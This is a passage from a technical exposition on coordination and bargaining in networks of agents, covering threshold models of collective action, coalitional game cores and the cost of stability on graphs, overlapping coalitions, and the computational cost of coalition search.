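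The same four links can also form a "kite", a triangle with a fourth person attached to one corner. The three people in the triangle have *common knowledge* that all three are willing, which means that each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on without end. All three join, while the fourth stays at home.

In Chwe's model, a communication network creates common knowledge among people who act at the same stage and informs them about earlier stages. The lecture notes *Play on networks 3* (2005) illustrate this with four people whose thresholds are 2, 2, 4 and 4. The two with low thresholds talk to each other, which is enough for them to act. Both also inform the other two, who talk to each other and then join.

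This design depends on knowing everyone's threshold. De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, shows that a designer who knows only the highest threshold, $t$, can choose any $t$ people as a core and have each of them inform everyone else, inside and outside the core. With 20 people and a highest threshold of 5, this takes 95 one-way links, compared with 380 if everyone informs everyone else.

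### Close friends and distant contacts

If spreading news is all that matters, far-reaching links are better. Chwe compares two networks of thirty people who each hear from three others. Within four steps, each person gets news from almost everyone if the links are scattered, but from only about a third of the people if the links are local, because friends of friends are then mostly friends already.

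Collective action can reverse the ranking. In the simulations in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999), local links worked better when thresholds were low, and scattered links worked better when they were high. This happens because, when everyone has the same threshold $\theta$ and news travels one link per period, a person joins at time $t$ only if they know of $\theta$ people who are all within $t$ links of one another. Local links produce small groups of this kind almost at once, but large groups have to wait until news has crossed the network, which takes longer when links are local. By the same rule, everyone in the square joins after two periods, because all four people are within two links of one another.

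Evidence from real movements is suggestive at best. Chwe cites research by McAdam on volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Taking part was correlated with having a close tie to another potential volunteer, but not with having a weak one. The effect of close ties disappeared when a later analysis accounted for which organisations people belonged to. Chwe replies that close ties and organisational membership may both be signs of belonging to a group whose willingness is common knowledge. That is plausible, but confirming it would require data on whether people's friends knew each other.

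The advantage of tight groups in the model also depends on a strong assumption, that people join only if they are certain that enough others will. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2020) points out that in a large random network where half of all pairs are linked, large groups in which everyone knows everyone are unlikely. Yet each person sees about half the population and should have a good idea of what the rest will do. In the paper's model, a person joins if the chance of a large enough turnout is at least some level $p$, and coordination no longer requires tight groups. Its algorithm for finding which turnouts are possible uses only the number of links each person has, not who is linked to whom. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2019) likewise finds that long links speed up the spread of behaviour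 when people don't follow their thresholds exactly.

A shared place to post messages can create common knowledge among people who have no direct link. *Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model* (Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2014) describes friends who write on each other's "walls", which all the owner's friends can read. This would be enough for the four people in the square, but not for five people in a ring with thresholds of four. Each of the five learns everyone's threshold from the walls but can't see that the two people on the far side are linked, so can't tell what those two know. If all five also knew the shape of the network, they would all join. A designer may therefore get more from publishing a map of the links than from adding another link.

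### What repeated interaction changes

Agents who keep meeting can correct some early mismatches. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studies an infinite population in which each agent repeatedly chooses its best response to what its neighbours did last time. An agent adopts a new action when more than a share $q$ of its neighbours have done so. The action can spread from a small group to everyone on a line if $q$ is below 1/2, but on a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, $q$ must be below 1/4.

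A group stops the spread if every member has at least a share $1-q$ of its links inside the group. When the two actions are equally good, $q$ is 1/2, and such groups are the stable communities described earlier. The tight communities that let agents match quickly can therefore also preserve different conventions on either side of a border, at least if indifferent agents keep their current action.

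Occasional mistakes can break such deadlocks. Hutchcroft and colleagues describe a 1993 paper by Ellison on a large finite population whose agents usually, but not always, choose their best response. The agents settle on one action quickly if they interact locally, but extremely slowly if everyone interacts equally with everyone else. Repetition also lets information travel further, but only by one link per round. After $t$ rounds, Theorem 3 applies with a radius of $t$, so neighbours on a large tree-like network can't be highly correlated until messages have had time to cross much of it.

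### Extending the radius or redrawing the network

For a given radius, the designer can look for the split with the fewest cross-links. The share of links that cross is the inefficiency that leaders can achieve. Repeating the search for a few larger radii shows whether more reach is worthwhile. It is worthwhile on a ring or a grid, where doubling the radius roughly halves the inefficiency.

On the tree-like network, extending the radius only part of the way is nearly useless. Going from a radius of 4 to 10 increases the size of a leader's community from 46 agents to 3,070, but only lowers the best inefficiency from 0.348 to 0.334. The designer should either leave the radius alone or extend it until one leader reaches everybody. Reaching everybody may not be very hard, because paths between agents in a branching network are short. With 3,000 agents, a leader might reach everyone in little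 more than ten steps, whereas on a ring of 3,000 it would take 1,500. A signal that everyone can see, such as a broadcast coin toss, can also coordinate the whole group, without any relaying.

The alternative is to redraw the network. The agents could be arranged like a ladder, in two long rows, with each agent linked to its neighbors on either side and to the agent opposite. Each agent would still have three links. With a radius of 10, a leader can reach a stretch of 19 rungs. Each rung accounts for three links, and two links cross at each border, so inefficiency is $2/57$, or about 0.035. This is roughly a tenth of the inefficiency of the tree-like network with the same number of links per agent.

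Redrawing works only if it changes which agents have to match. In the model, the same links carry messages and determine which agents need to agree. If a designer only removes message channels between two teams whose members still depend on each other, the mismatches remain and the agents have fewer ways to avoid them. The designer would have to reassign the work so that agents who need to match are mostly in the same community. For collective action, connecting people's contacts to one another can be enough, as in the kite.

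Neither remedy is available when the work ties each agent to others all over the network and the deadline comes before messages can cross it. If the resulting network isn't amenable, no strategy can make nearly all neighbours match, and the designer has to fix a convention beforehand or accept the mismatches. More reach won't help a protest with too few willing people, and it may not help if agents have a reason to mislead. De Jaegher notes Aumann's argument that a promise to act isn't credible when the sender wants others to act whether or not it does, although such promises have helped people coordinate in experiments.

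## Dividing effort and gains when groups overlap or links are missing

Links let agents bargain as well as coordinate. If agents earn money together and then have to share it, one who could earn more elsewhere may leave. If $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ can earn and $x_i$ is agent $i$'s pay, a division of the agents' total earnings is in the core when every permitted group $S$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ \ge\ v(S).$$

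Every extra permitted group adds a condition, and the agents may not earn enough to meet them all.

### Three players and a missing link

Any two of three players can earn 1 together. All three together also earn 1, and a player alone earns nothing. If every player has a link to the other two, each pair has to receive at least 1:

$$x_1+x_2\ge1,\qquad x_2+x_3\ge1,\qquad x_1+x_3\ge1.$$

Each player appears in two of these conditions, so adding the conditions shows that the players need at least 1.5 in total. They earn only 1, so the core is empty. For example, if they share equally, any two can leave and get 1/2 each instead of 1/3.

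In Myerson's 1977 model, a group can earn money only if it is one of the connected sets described earlier. If players 1 and 3 lose their link, they can no longer earn anything without player 2, so the third condition disappears. The other two conditions can now both be met. Players 1 and 2 must receive the whole 1 between them, which leaves nothing for player 3, and players 2 and 3 must also receive the whole 1, which leaves nothing for player 1. The only division in the core therefore gives everything to player 2.

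*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) gives the general rule for games in which every group earns either 1 or nothing. The core is empty unless at least one agent belongs to every group that can earn 1. If there are such agents, they receive everything.

The *Myerson value* divides the money less harshly. It is the Shapley value of the game with missing links, and it measures the bargaining power that the parties in Kishishita's model compete for. Suppose the players arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which its arrival raises the group's earnings. With all three links, the second player to arrive always receives 1, so each player gets 1/3 on average. Without the link between players 1 and 3, player 2 receives 1 whenever it arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Player 1 receives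 1 only in the order 2, 1, 3, and player 3 only in the order 2, 3, 1. The values for players 1, 2 and 3 are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Players 1 and 3 each lose 1/6 when the link is removed, and Myerson treated this equal loss as a requirement of fairness. But the resulting division is not stable, because players 1 and 2 receive 5/6 between them and could earn 1 without player 3. A designer may therefore have to choose between a division that seems fair and one that no group can improve on by leaving.

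### Paying agents to stay

An outsider can keep the group together by offering extra money that is paid only if nobody leaves. Bachrach and colleagues call the smallest payment that works the *cost of stability*. With all three links the cost is 0.5, because each player can then receive 0.5 and no pair could earn more by leaving.

More generally, suppose any $q$ of $n$ identical agents can earn 1, and all $n$ together also earn 1. The agents then need a total of $n/q$. If any 20 of 30 agents can do the work, the total is 1.5. It falls to about 1.03 if the work takes 29 of them, and to 1 if it takes all 30, because then the group can't do without any agent.

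The payment can be much larger when different groups have different values. Bachrach and colleagues prove that if separate groups never lose by merging, the total needed for $n$ agents is at most $\sqrt n$ times what they earn. Some games come close to this limit, so 100 agents could need almost ten times their earnings.

### Networks without loops

A tree is a connected network with no loops, such as a line or an organisation chart. In *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks*, Meir, Zick and colleagues credit Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992) with showing that the core is never empty when the network is a tree. Demange (2004) proved this again and gave an efficient way to find a division in the core. If merging groups can lose money, the agents may earn more in several separate groups, and the result then applies to the partition that earns the most.

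Demange's method starts at the ends of the tree and works towards an agent whom the designer has chosen to come last. Each agent receives just enough to satisfy the most demanding group that it can form with agents further out on its own branch:

$$x_i=\max_{S}\Big(v(S)-\sum_{j\in S,\ j\ne i}x_j\Big).$$

Here $S$ can be any connected group that contains agent $i$ and otherwise only agents beyond it. Every connected group has one member closest to the last agent, and the method satisfies the group when it reaches that member.

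The agents can also earn enough to cover these payments. One group's demand sets the last agent's payment, so that group receives exactly what it can earn. Removing that group leaves smaller trees, and in each of them the agent closest to the removed group also belongs to a group that receives exactly what it can earn. Repeating this step divides all the agents into such groups, so the total paid can't exceed what the best partition earns.

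Suppose three firms are on a line. Firms 1 and 2 can earn 6 together, firms 2 and 3 can earn 8, all three can earn 9, and a firm alone earns nothing. If firm 1 comes last, firm 3 receives 0, firm 2 receives 8 and firm 1 receives the remaining 1.

| Last firm | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

All three divisions are in the core, but each firm gets the most when it comes last. A designer who doesn't want to favour one firm can average the three divisions, since an average of core divisions is also in the core. The firms then receive 1/3, 7 2/3 and 1.

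*Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (Bousquet, Li and Vetta, 2018) reports an earlier result that a connected network guarantees a stable division (a non-empty core), whatever its groups can earn, only if it has no loops. Any loop can be cut into three stretches. If a group can earn 1 when it contains at least two whole stretches, the stretches are in the same position as the three players with all their links, and a stable division would require 1.5 when the agents can earn only 1.

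### Networks with a few loops

*Treewidth* measures how close a network is to a tree. To find it, we put the agents into bags, which may overlap, and join the bags into a tree. There are three rules:

- Every agent is in at least one bag.
- Any two agents with a link are together in at least one bag.
- The bags that contain a given agent form an unbroken part of the tree.

The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. A line of three agents fits into the bags {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so its treewidth is 1, as it is for every tree. A ring of four agents fits into {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, so its treewidth is 2. If all $n$ agents are linked to one another, one bag must hold them all, so the treewidth is $n-1$.

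Meir and colleagues prove that on a network of treewidth $k$, the agents never need more than $k+1$ times what they can earn in the best partition. If every connected group earns either 1 or nothing, suitable payments come from the following method:

1. Choose one bag as the root, and start with the bags farthest from it.
2. At each bag, look at the remaining agents in that bag and in the bags beyond it. If they include a group that can earn 1, pay 1 to each remaining agent in the bag, then remove every agent in that bag or beyond it.
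3. Move towards the root and repeat.

Every group that can earn 1 ends up with at least one paid member. A group with no paid member would have to lie entirely beyond the bag where the method first removed one of its members, but then a bag further out would already have triggered a payment. Each round pays at most $k+1$, the largest number of agents a bag can hold, and removes a separate group that could have earned 1. The total is therefore at most $k+1$ times what these groups could earn together. For games with other values, Meir and colleagues apply the result in layers, starting with the smallest positive value.

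This limit is the best possible when the treewidth is 2 or more. For treewidth 2, Meir and colleagues construct a game in which 24 agents need three times their earnings. If the bags form a line instead of a branching tree, $k$ times their earnings is enough, so the limit for a ring is 2 instead of 3.

Meir and colleagues show that the payment can be arbitrarily large even if no agent has more than six links. The same is true in square grids, where no agent has more than four. Suppose 100 agents form a 10 × 10 grid, and a connected group can earn 1 if it includes a whole row and a whole column. Any two such groups share a member, so only one can work at a time, and the agents earn only 1 in total. There are 100 combinations of a row and a column, and the agents in each must together be paid at least 1, or they could earn more on their own. Each agent belongs to 19 combinations, so adding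 up these 100 conditions counts each agent's pay 19 times. The total payment must therefore be at least $100/19$, or about 5.3.

Bousquet and colleagues call a collection of connected groups a *thicket* if every two of them share a member. Each thicket has a smallest set of agents that includes someone from every group, and the *thicket number* is the size of the largest of these sets across all thickets in the network. The agents never need more than their earnings multiplied by the thicket number. The thicket number is never higher than the treewidth limit and can be about half as large.

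| Network of 100 agents | Treewidth limit | Thicket limit | Limit for any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 100 | 50 | 10 |

These limits apply to the worst possible earnings, so a designer who knows $v$ should calculate the payment directly. A linear program can find it by minimising total pay subject to one condition for each connected group. With 20 agents, the number of such groups ranges from 210 if the agents form a line to more than a million if they are all linked to one another. Meir and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest payment remains computationally hard in general, even when the treewidth is as low as 2.

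### When cutting a link helps

Cutting a link can disconnect some groups but can't connect new ones, so any division that satisfied every connected group before still satisfies those that remain. If the agents can still earn as much in total, the set of stable divisions either stays the same or grows.

Suppose the three firms on the line gain a link between firms 1 and 3, which can now earn 5 together. For no pair to do better on its own, the three firms must receive at least $(6+8+5)/2=9.5$ in total. They still earn only 9, so the new link has made the core empty, and cutting it would restore stability. When agents share a goal, an extra group helps because it can move them out of a poor outcome, but here the extra pair adds another claim on the 9 without increasing the total.

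Cutting a link can also destroy stability if a valuable group depends on it. Suppose the three players, any two of whom can earn 1 together, are also linked to a fourth, who earns nothing without them but raises the total for all four to 1.5. Paying the first three players 0.5 each and the fourth nothing is stable. If the fourth player loses its links, the total falls to 1 and the core is empty again. Before cutting a link, the designer should check what the agents can earn without it.

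### Splitting time between groups

An agent can also join several groups at once. Overlap helped agents with a shared goal escape poor outcomes, and it can put idle time to use. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2010) describes a group by a list $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, where $r_i$ is the share of agent $i$'s time that goes to the group. The group earns $v(r)$. An agent's shares across all groups can't add up to more than 1, and only agents who contribute to a group can receive money from it.

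Suppose three agents have one unit of time each, and a task pays 10 if two agents each give it half a unit. There are plenty of these tasks, but a group can have at most two members. If the groups have to be separate, two agents can do two tasks together and earn 20, while the third has no partner. If the groups may overlap, each of the three pairs can do one task, which uses all the agents' time and earns 30.

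Overlap also makes a stable division possible. Any two agents could earn 20 by working only with each other, so a stable division needs a total of at least 30, by the same calculation as for the three players. With separate groups, the three agents earn only 20, so the core is empty. With overlapping groups, they earn exactly 30, and the only division in the core gives each agent 10.

This fixes each agent's total but not how each pair divides the 10 from its task. Every pair could split its task 5–5. Alternatively, agent 1 could take 8 from its task with agent 2, agent 2 could take 8 from its task with agent 3, and agent 3 could take 8 from its task with agent 1. Each agent would still receive 10 in total, but 8 would come from one task and only 2 from the other, which may tempt it to drop the second task and keep the first.

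### What partners pay someone who leaves

Whether an agent gains by dropping one task depends on how its partners in the other tasks react. Zick, Markakis and Elkind (2014), in *Arbitration and Stability in Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, give the example of a vendor who has agreed to sell one ton of sugar to one buyer for \$500 and two tons to another for \$900. A third buyer then offers \$700 for one ton. Cancelling the \$500 sale gains the vendor \$200 if the \$900 buyer keeps their deal. If that buyer cancels too, the vendor gets \$700 instead of \$1,400 and has two tons of unsold sugar.

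When groups are separate, this problem doesn't arise, because an agent who leaves its group has no other partners. With overlapping groups, the designer has to specify what the remaining partners will pay. Chalkiadakis and colleagues propose the conservative, refined and optimistic rules below, and Zick and colleagues add the sensitive rule:

- *Conservative*: partners who stay pay the leavers nothing from any task, even one that the leavers haven't touched.
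- *Sensitive*: the leavers lose their pay from a task if anyone staying in it also belongs to a task from which they have withdrawn time. Their other partners pay as before.
- *Refined*: the leavers keep their pay from every task to which they still contribute as much as before, whoever their partners are.
- *Optimistic*: the leavers may even withdraw time from a task and still share in it. The partners who stay receive their old pay, and the leavers get whatever is left.

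Leaving is less attractive under a stricter rule, so an outcome that is stable under a generous rule is also stable under a stricter one. The optimistic core is therefore inside the refined core, which is inside the sensitive core, which is inside the conservative core.

In the example with three agents, suppose each could also earn 3 alone from half a unit of time. Under the conservative rule, an agent who drops one task loses its pay from both and can earn only 6 alone, so the 8–2 splits are stable. Under the sensitive rule, agent 1 can drop its task with agent 3 and still keep the 8 from its task with agent 2, who has lost nothing. Agent 1 then earns 3 alone with the freed time, for a total of 11 instead of 10. To prevent this, each agent has to receive at least 3 from each task.

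An example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues shows how the other rules differ. Company 1 has 4 units of a resource and company 2 has 6. A large project needs 5 units and pays 15, while a small one needs 4 units and pays 10. The companies do best by running two large projects together. In every row of the table, each company receives 15 in total. Each pair of numbers lists company 1's amount first.

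| Units given to each project | Pay from each project | Conservative and sensitive | Refined | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4 and 3 + 2 | 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| 2 + 3 and 2 + 3 | 3 + 12 and 12 + 3 | Stable | Stable | Unstable |
| 2 + 3 and 2 + 3 | 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 | Stable | Stable | Stable |

In the first row, company 2 can take its 4 units out of the first project and run a small project alone. If it keeps its 7 from the second project, it earns 17 in total. The sensitive rule prevents this because company 2 has the same partner in both projects, and that partner has just lost money.

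In the second row, company 2 has only 3 units in each project, so leaving one of them doesn't free enough for a small project. Under the optimistic rule, it can also take 1 unit out of the first project, which becomes a small project paying 10. Company 1 still receives 3 of that, and company 2 gets the other 7. Company 2 then leaves the second project, which gives it 4 free units, enough for a small project that pays another 10, for a total of 17. In the third row, the same move would bring in only 3 + 10 = 13, because company 1 is entitled to 7 from the first project. Zick and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent's total pay stays the same but has to be spread more widely over its tasks as the rule becomes more generous.

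A generous rule can also leave no stable outcome. In another example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, three agents have 8 hours each. A large task needs 6 hours from each agent and pays 300, and a small task needs 4 hours in total and pays 2. After the large task, each agent has 2 hours left, so any two can do the small task without the third. Under the optimistic rule, those two also keep their pay from the large task. This has the same structure as the earlier game with three players, with a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Each pair must receive at least 2 from the small task, or it will do better without the third agent. Satisfying all three pairs would therefore take at least 3 in total, but the small task pays only 2.

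The refined rule allows a stable outcome in which agents 1 and 2 each put 7 hours into the large task and agent 3 puts in 6. Any two agents then have at most 3 hours left, too few for the small task. An agent that took an hour back would lose its 100 from the large task, even though the task doesn't need that hour.

The designer can write other exit terms into a contract, including fines. *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games for Emerging Communication Networks* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of the optimistic rule in which agents who leave must also make up any shortfall in their old partners' payoffs. Leaving is then profitable only if it raises the total that all the agents earn. Suppose players 1 and 2 split a payoff of 1 equally, and player 3 offers player 2 a better deal. Players 2 and 3 could earn 1 together, but they would owe player 1 the lost 1/2. That would leave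 them only 1/2 to share, so player 2 couldn't gain. These terms can keep a group together even when the ordinary core is empty. They also protect very unequal divisions, since a player who receives nothing still couldn't gain by leaving, so agents may refuse to join under them.

### Why stable outcomes earn the most

Chalkiadakis and colleagues prove that every outcome in the conservative core maximises welfare, meaning the agents' total earnings. The cores for the other three rules are inside the conservative core, so the result holds for them too.

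The proof must account for agents being unable to pay anyone outside their group. In an example from Zick and colleagues, any group of two or three agents earns 6 and a single agent earns 1. If all three work together, they get 2 each. They could earn 7 in total by splitting into a pair and a single agent, but the single agent would object to getting only 1. The pair can still leave without that agent's consent and get 3 each, so the original outcome is not stable.

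The same happens in general. Let $v^*(S)$ be the most that the agents in $S$ can earn by dividing their time among themselves in the best way, and suppose they currently receive less. Under their best plan, some of them gain. If an agent who gains receives money from a task it shares with an agent who doesn't, it can pass a little of that money to the other agent. Once no such transfer is possible, the agents who gain receive nothing from tasks they share with the others, so they can leave without them and all be better off. An outcome is therefore in the conservative core exactly when every set $S$ receives at least $v^*(S)$. In particular, the set of all agents earns as much as possible in any such outcome.

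Chalkiadakis and colleagues assume four things about $v$:

- Giving a group more time never lowers its earnings.
- A small change in contributions changes earnings only slightly.
- The agents' total earnings have an upper limit.
- The agents never need more than some fixed number of groups.

The half-unit tasks break the second condition, because their pay jumps from 0 to 10. Chalkiadakis and colleagues give a separate proof for tasks that need a fixed total amount of a resource. Zick and colleagues replace the four conditions with the single requirement that, for any amount of time the agents have, there is a best way to use it. This requirement covers the half-unit tasks too.

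The result doesn't protect people outside the game. The three firms that merged earned more together, but their buyers lost more than the firms gained. It also gives no guarantee if the core is empty. To check whether the conservative core is empty, the designer can treat $v^*(S)$ as the earnings of each group $S$ in an ordinary game without overlap. Zick and colleagues prove that the conservative core is non-empty exactly when the core of this ordinary game is. For the half-unit tasks, $v^*$ is 0 for one agent, 20 for two and 30 for three, which is just enough to pay each agent 10.

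### Finding a stable outcome

Even one agent can face a hard problem when it has to choose which tasks fit into its time. Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, a later paper on computation, identify conditions under which a computer can find a stable outcome efficiently, or establish that there is none:

- Resources come in whole units, and no agent has a very large number of them.
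- Groups are small.
- The links between agents who may work together form a tree.
- Partners react to leavers in a simple way.

Whether a computer can find a stable division efficiently can depend on the reaction rule alone. For tasks that need a fixed total amount of a resource, finding a division in the conservative core is efficient if the amounts are not too large, but the same problem is NP-hard under the refined rule.

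The problem can still be solved on networks with a few loops, but the running time grows quickly with the treewidth $k$. If no agent has more than $W$ units, the running time depends on $W^k$. With 10 units per agent, $W^k$ rises from 10 on a tree to 1,000 at a treewidth of 3. Low treewidth helps here, but it doesn't make the smallest payment in Myerson's model easy to find, probably because that model allows connected groups of any size.

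Some types of task guarantee a stable outcome whatever the network looks like. In a *linear bottleneck game*, a task's earnings are proportional to the smallest contribution among the agents it needs. Zick and colleagues prove that these games always have a non-empty core, even under a very generous rule.

A designer can sometimes find a stable division by setting a price for time. Wang and colleagues describe three developers who each work 8 hours a day. A big project needs 12 hours a day and pays a bonus of 2,400, while a small one needs 8 hours and pays 1,000. The developers earn at most 3,400 if they form separate teams that each take one project, but they can complete two big projects and earn 4,800 if one of them splits the day between working with each of the other two.

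Suppose each developer receives 200 an hour, or 1,600 in total. No project pays more than 200 for each hour it needs, so developers who leave can't do better by working only with one another. If they keep some of their hours in an old project, their partners there still receive 200 an hour, and at most 200 remains for each hour the leavers contribute. The division is therefore stable under all four rules. The same check works for other tasks if the agents' time is fully in use, every current task pays exactly the price of the time it uses, and no possible task would pay more than the price of the time it needs.

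## Counting the cost of coordination and choosing which links to keep

Agents can coordinate only if they have time to compare their options and exchange messages. Every extra group or link uses computing time, bandwidth or energy, so the designer has to weigh the improvement against the resources used.

### One round of checks

The number of welfare evaluations in a round rises steeply with group size. The table gives this number for 25 agents with 10 actions each, if every group of a given size takes one turn. The last column assumes each evaluation takes a millisecond.

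| Group size | Groups | Combinations per group | Evaluations per round | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 250 | 0.25 seconds |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 2,300 | 1,000 | 2.3 million | 38 minutes |
| 4 | 12,650 | 10,000 | 126.5 million | 35 hours |
| 5 | 53,130 | 100,000 | 5.3 billion | 61 days |

A warehouse could wait 30 seconds for its robots to check every pair, but a platoon of cars could not.

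### Fixed-order and random-order updates

Ferguson and colleagues study two ways for groups to take turns. In the *round-robin* procedure, all groups of exactly $k$ agents move in a fixed order, and each best-responds to the current actions. It stops after a full round without any change. The result is a $k$-strong equilibrium because, when all agents share a goal, any improvement a smaller group could make is also available to a group of $k$ that contains it.

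For $n$ agents with $m$ actions each, they give a worst-case total on the order of

$$m^n\Big(\frac{m}{m-1}\Big)^k$$

evaluations. With ten actions, each extra group member multiplies this by only 10/9. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that group decisions don't take drastically more evaluations than individual ones in the worst case.

The proof doesn't fully support this, because it assumes that each round rules out joint actions that no earlier round has ruled out. Suppose two agents, each with ten actions, decide alone, starting at (1, 1). Welfare rises by 1 at each step along the staircase (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) and so on up to (10, 10), and is 0 elsewhere. The agents climb two steps per round, so they need nine rounds to reach (10, 10), but the proof allows only six.

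Until the system settles, a group never faces the same combination of outsiders' actions on two of its turns. There are $m^{n-k}$ such combinations, so a safer bound on the total is about $\binom{n}{k}m^n$ evaluations.

Neither bound helps much in choosing a group size. With 25 agents and ten actions each, both bounds exceed $10^{25}$, the number of evaluations needed to check every joint action once. Ferguson and colleagues note that the slowest cases for single agents are fragile and expect the same for groups, but haven't proved it.

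The second procedure picks groups at random. It draws a group size $z$ with probability $p_z$, and then a group of that size. Ferguson and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average welfare over the first $T$ updates:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}W(a^t)\Big]\ \ge\ \frac{T-1}{2T}\cdot\frac{\sum_z p_z\lambda_z}{1+\sum_z p_z\mu_z}\,W(a^{\text{opt}}).$$

Here $\lambda_z$ and $\mu_z$ are the non-negative smoothness numbers for groups of size $z$. Over a long run, average welfare is at least about half of the smoothness guarantee. The factor of one half appears because the proof shows only that expected welfare meets the guarantee at least every other update. But welfare never falls when groups maximise it one at a time, so expected welfare stays at or above the guarantee once it gets there, and the factor seems unnecessary.

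In covering problems with many robots, the best value of $\mu$ is negative, and welfare can at first be below the value this formula gives. The earlier inequality for covering then shows how quickly the robots approach their guarantee. For 20 robots that start with nothing covered, the expected shortfall is at most 10% of the guarantee after 22 updates by single robots, 11 by pairs or 4 by groups of five. With ten actions per robot, these updates take 220, 1,100 and 400,000 evaluations. The guarantee is only slightly higher for groups of five than for single robots, despite the many extra evaluations.

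### Welfare per evaluation

The earlier simulation of 25 agents by Ferguson and colleagues uses randomly generated problems instead of the worst case. Each agent has between 1 and 10 actions, and each action includes any given resource with probability 0.25. Each resource has a random value. A resource with $x$ users contributes its value times $xe^{-x/5}$, which rises up to five users and then falls.

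Larger groups did better after the same number of updates, but after the same number of evaluations, the best group size depended on the target level of welfare. Small groups reached modest welfare with fewer evaluations, while large groups reached high welfare much more often. With an average of 5.5 actions per agent, a group of five must compare about 5,000 combinations, so one of its updates takes as many evaluations as about 900 updates by single agents.

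A designer could therefore let single agents make the easy improvements and bring in pairs or triples only when progress stops. Ferguson and colleagues didn't test such a schedule, but it would keep groups from spending time on changes that one agent could find alone.

### Finding the best separate teams

A designer who wants separate teams has to choose among all the partitions of the agents. The number of partitions grows quickly because each new agent can join any existing team or start its own. Ten agents have 115,975 partitions, and twenty have about 51.7 trillion.

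*Coalition structure generation* is the search for the partition with the highest total value, given the value $v(S)$ of every possible team. Exact algorithms can avoid checking every partition by solving small groups first. For each larger group, they then only compare keeping it together with splitting it in two and organising each part in the best way already found. This takes on the order of $3^n$ steps, because each agent can be in the first part, in the second part or outside the group. For 20 agents, $3^n$ is about 3.5 billion.

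*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that saves time by splitting only groups of certain sizes. With four agents, it can reach every partition by splitting only the full group and pairs, never a group of three. For larger problems, a program chooses these sizes in advance and divides the work among parallel processes. In the worst case, the search takes 1.0 second for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, compared with 3.7 and 24.7 seconds for an older algorithm. If each further agent triples the time, 30 agents would take about 14 hours.

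Searching for the best teams may take less time than estimating each team's value. Twenty agents can form more than a million different teams, so if each estimate requires a one-second simulation, estimating them all takes 12 days.

Exact algorithms can handle only about 30 to 40 agents. For larger systems, *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search that moves between partitions of the agents into teams by splitting a team or merging two. It continues from the most valuable partition it has not yet explored. When it finds a new best partition, it also tests partitions on a path between the old best and the new one, in case a mixture of the two is better.

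This search can handle thousands of agents, but it doesn't guarantee the best partition. In small problems with one type of random team values, it found the best partition in 91% of cases, compared with 7% and 5% for two older methods. For large problems, the best partition is unknown, so the researchers could only compare the methods with one another. In *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation*, Pusalkar and Adams also accept near-optimal teams when assigning very large groups of robots to tasks. Their problem gets harder as the number of robots or tasks grows.

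### How a network changes the search

The designer can reduce the number of partitions by requiring every team to be connected. If ten agents form a tree, each permitted partition comes from cutting some of its nine links, which leaves 512 partitions instead of 115,975. The search is especially easy on a line, where 100 agents have only 5,050 possible teams and a computer can find the best partition by working from one end to the other.

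The difficulty also depends on what determines a team's value. Bachrach, Kohli and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Coalition Structures in Cooperative Graph Games*, give each link a positive or negative weight, depending on how well the two agents work together. A team's value is the sum of the weights of the links inside it. On a tree, the best partition puts two linked agents in the same team exactly when their link is positive.

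A single loop of links can make it impossible to keep every gain and avoid every loss. Suppose agents 1 and 2 gain 3 from working together, agents 2 and 3 gain 2, and agents 1 and 3 lose 4. Putting all three in one team includes both gains but also the loss, for a total of 1. The best partition is {1, 2} and {3}, worth 3.

Finding the best partition is still efficient if the treewidth is small, but it is NP-complete even for networks that can be drawn flat without crossing links. For those networks, Bachrach and colleagues show how to find at most 18 partitions that avoid all negative links and together include every positive one. The best of these has at least 1/18 of the total positive weight. This guarantee is weak, but it doesn't get worse as the number of agents grows.

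### Switching links on and off

Fixed teams can be wasteful if agents affect each other strongly at some times and hardly at all at others. *Coalitional Control* (Fele, Maestre and Camacho, 2017) describes systems whose teams change with conditions. Each controller manages one part of a large system, such as a power grid, and joins others when their parts interact strongly enough to make joint planning worthwhile. Either a supervisor or the controllers themselves can choose the groups.

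The controllers often use *model predictive control*. They plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step, then plan again with new measurements. The links can therefore also change between steps.

In a simple example, two flood basins are each 1 metre too full. Pump $i$ lowers its own basin by $u_i$ and the other basin by $cu_i$, where $c$ depends on how far the gate between them is open. Each controller's cost is

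$$J_i=(1-u_i-cu_j)^2+u_i^2,$$

which is the square of the remaining excess plus the square of its own pumping effort. If each controller minimises its own cost, their total cost is $4/(2+c)^2$. If they minimise the total together, it is $2/(1+(1+c)^2)$.

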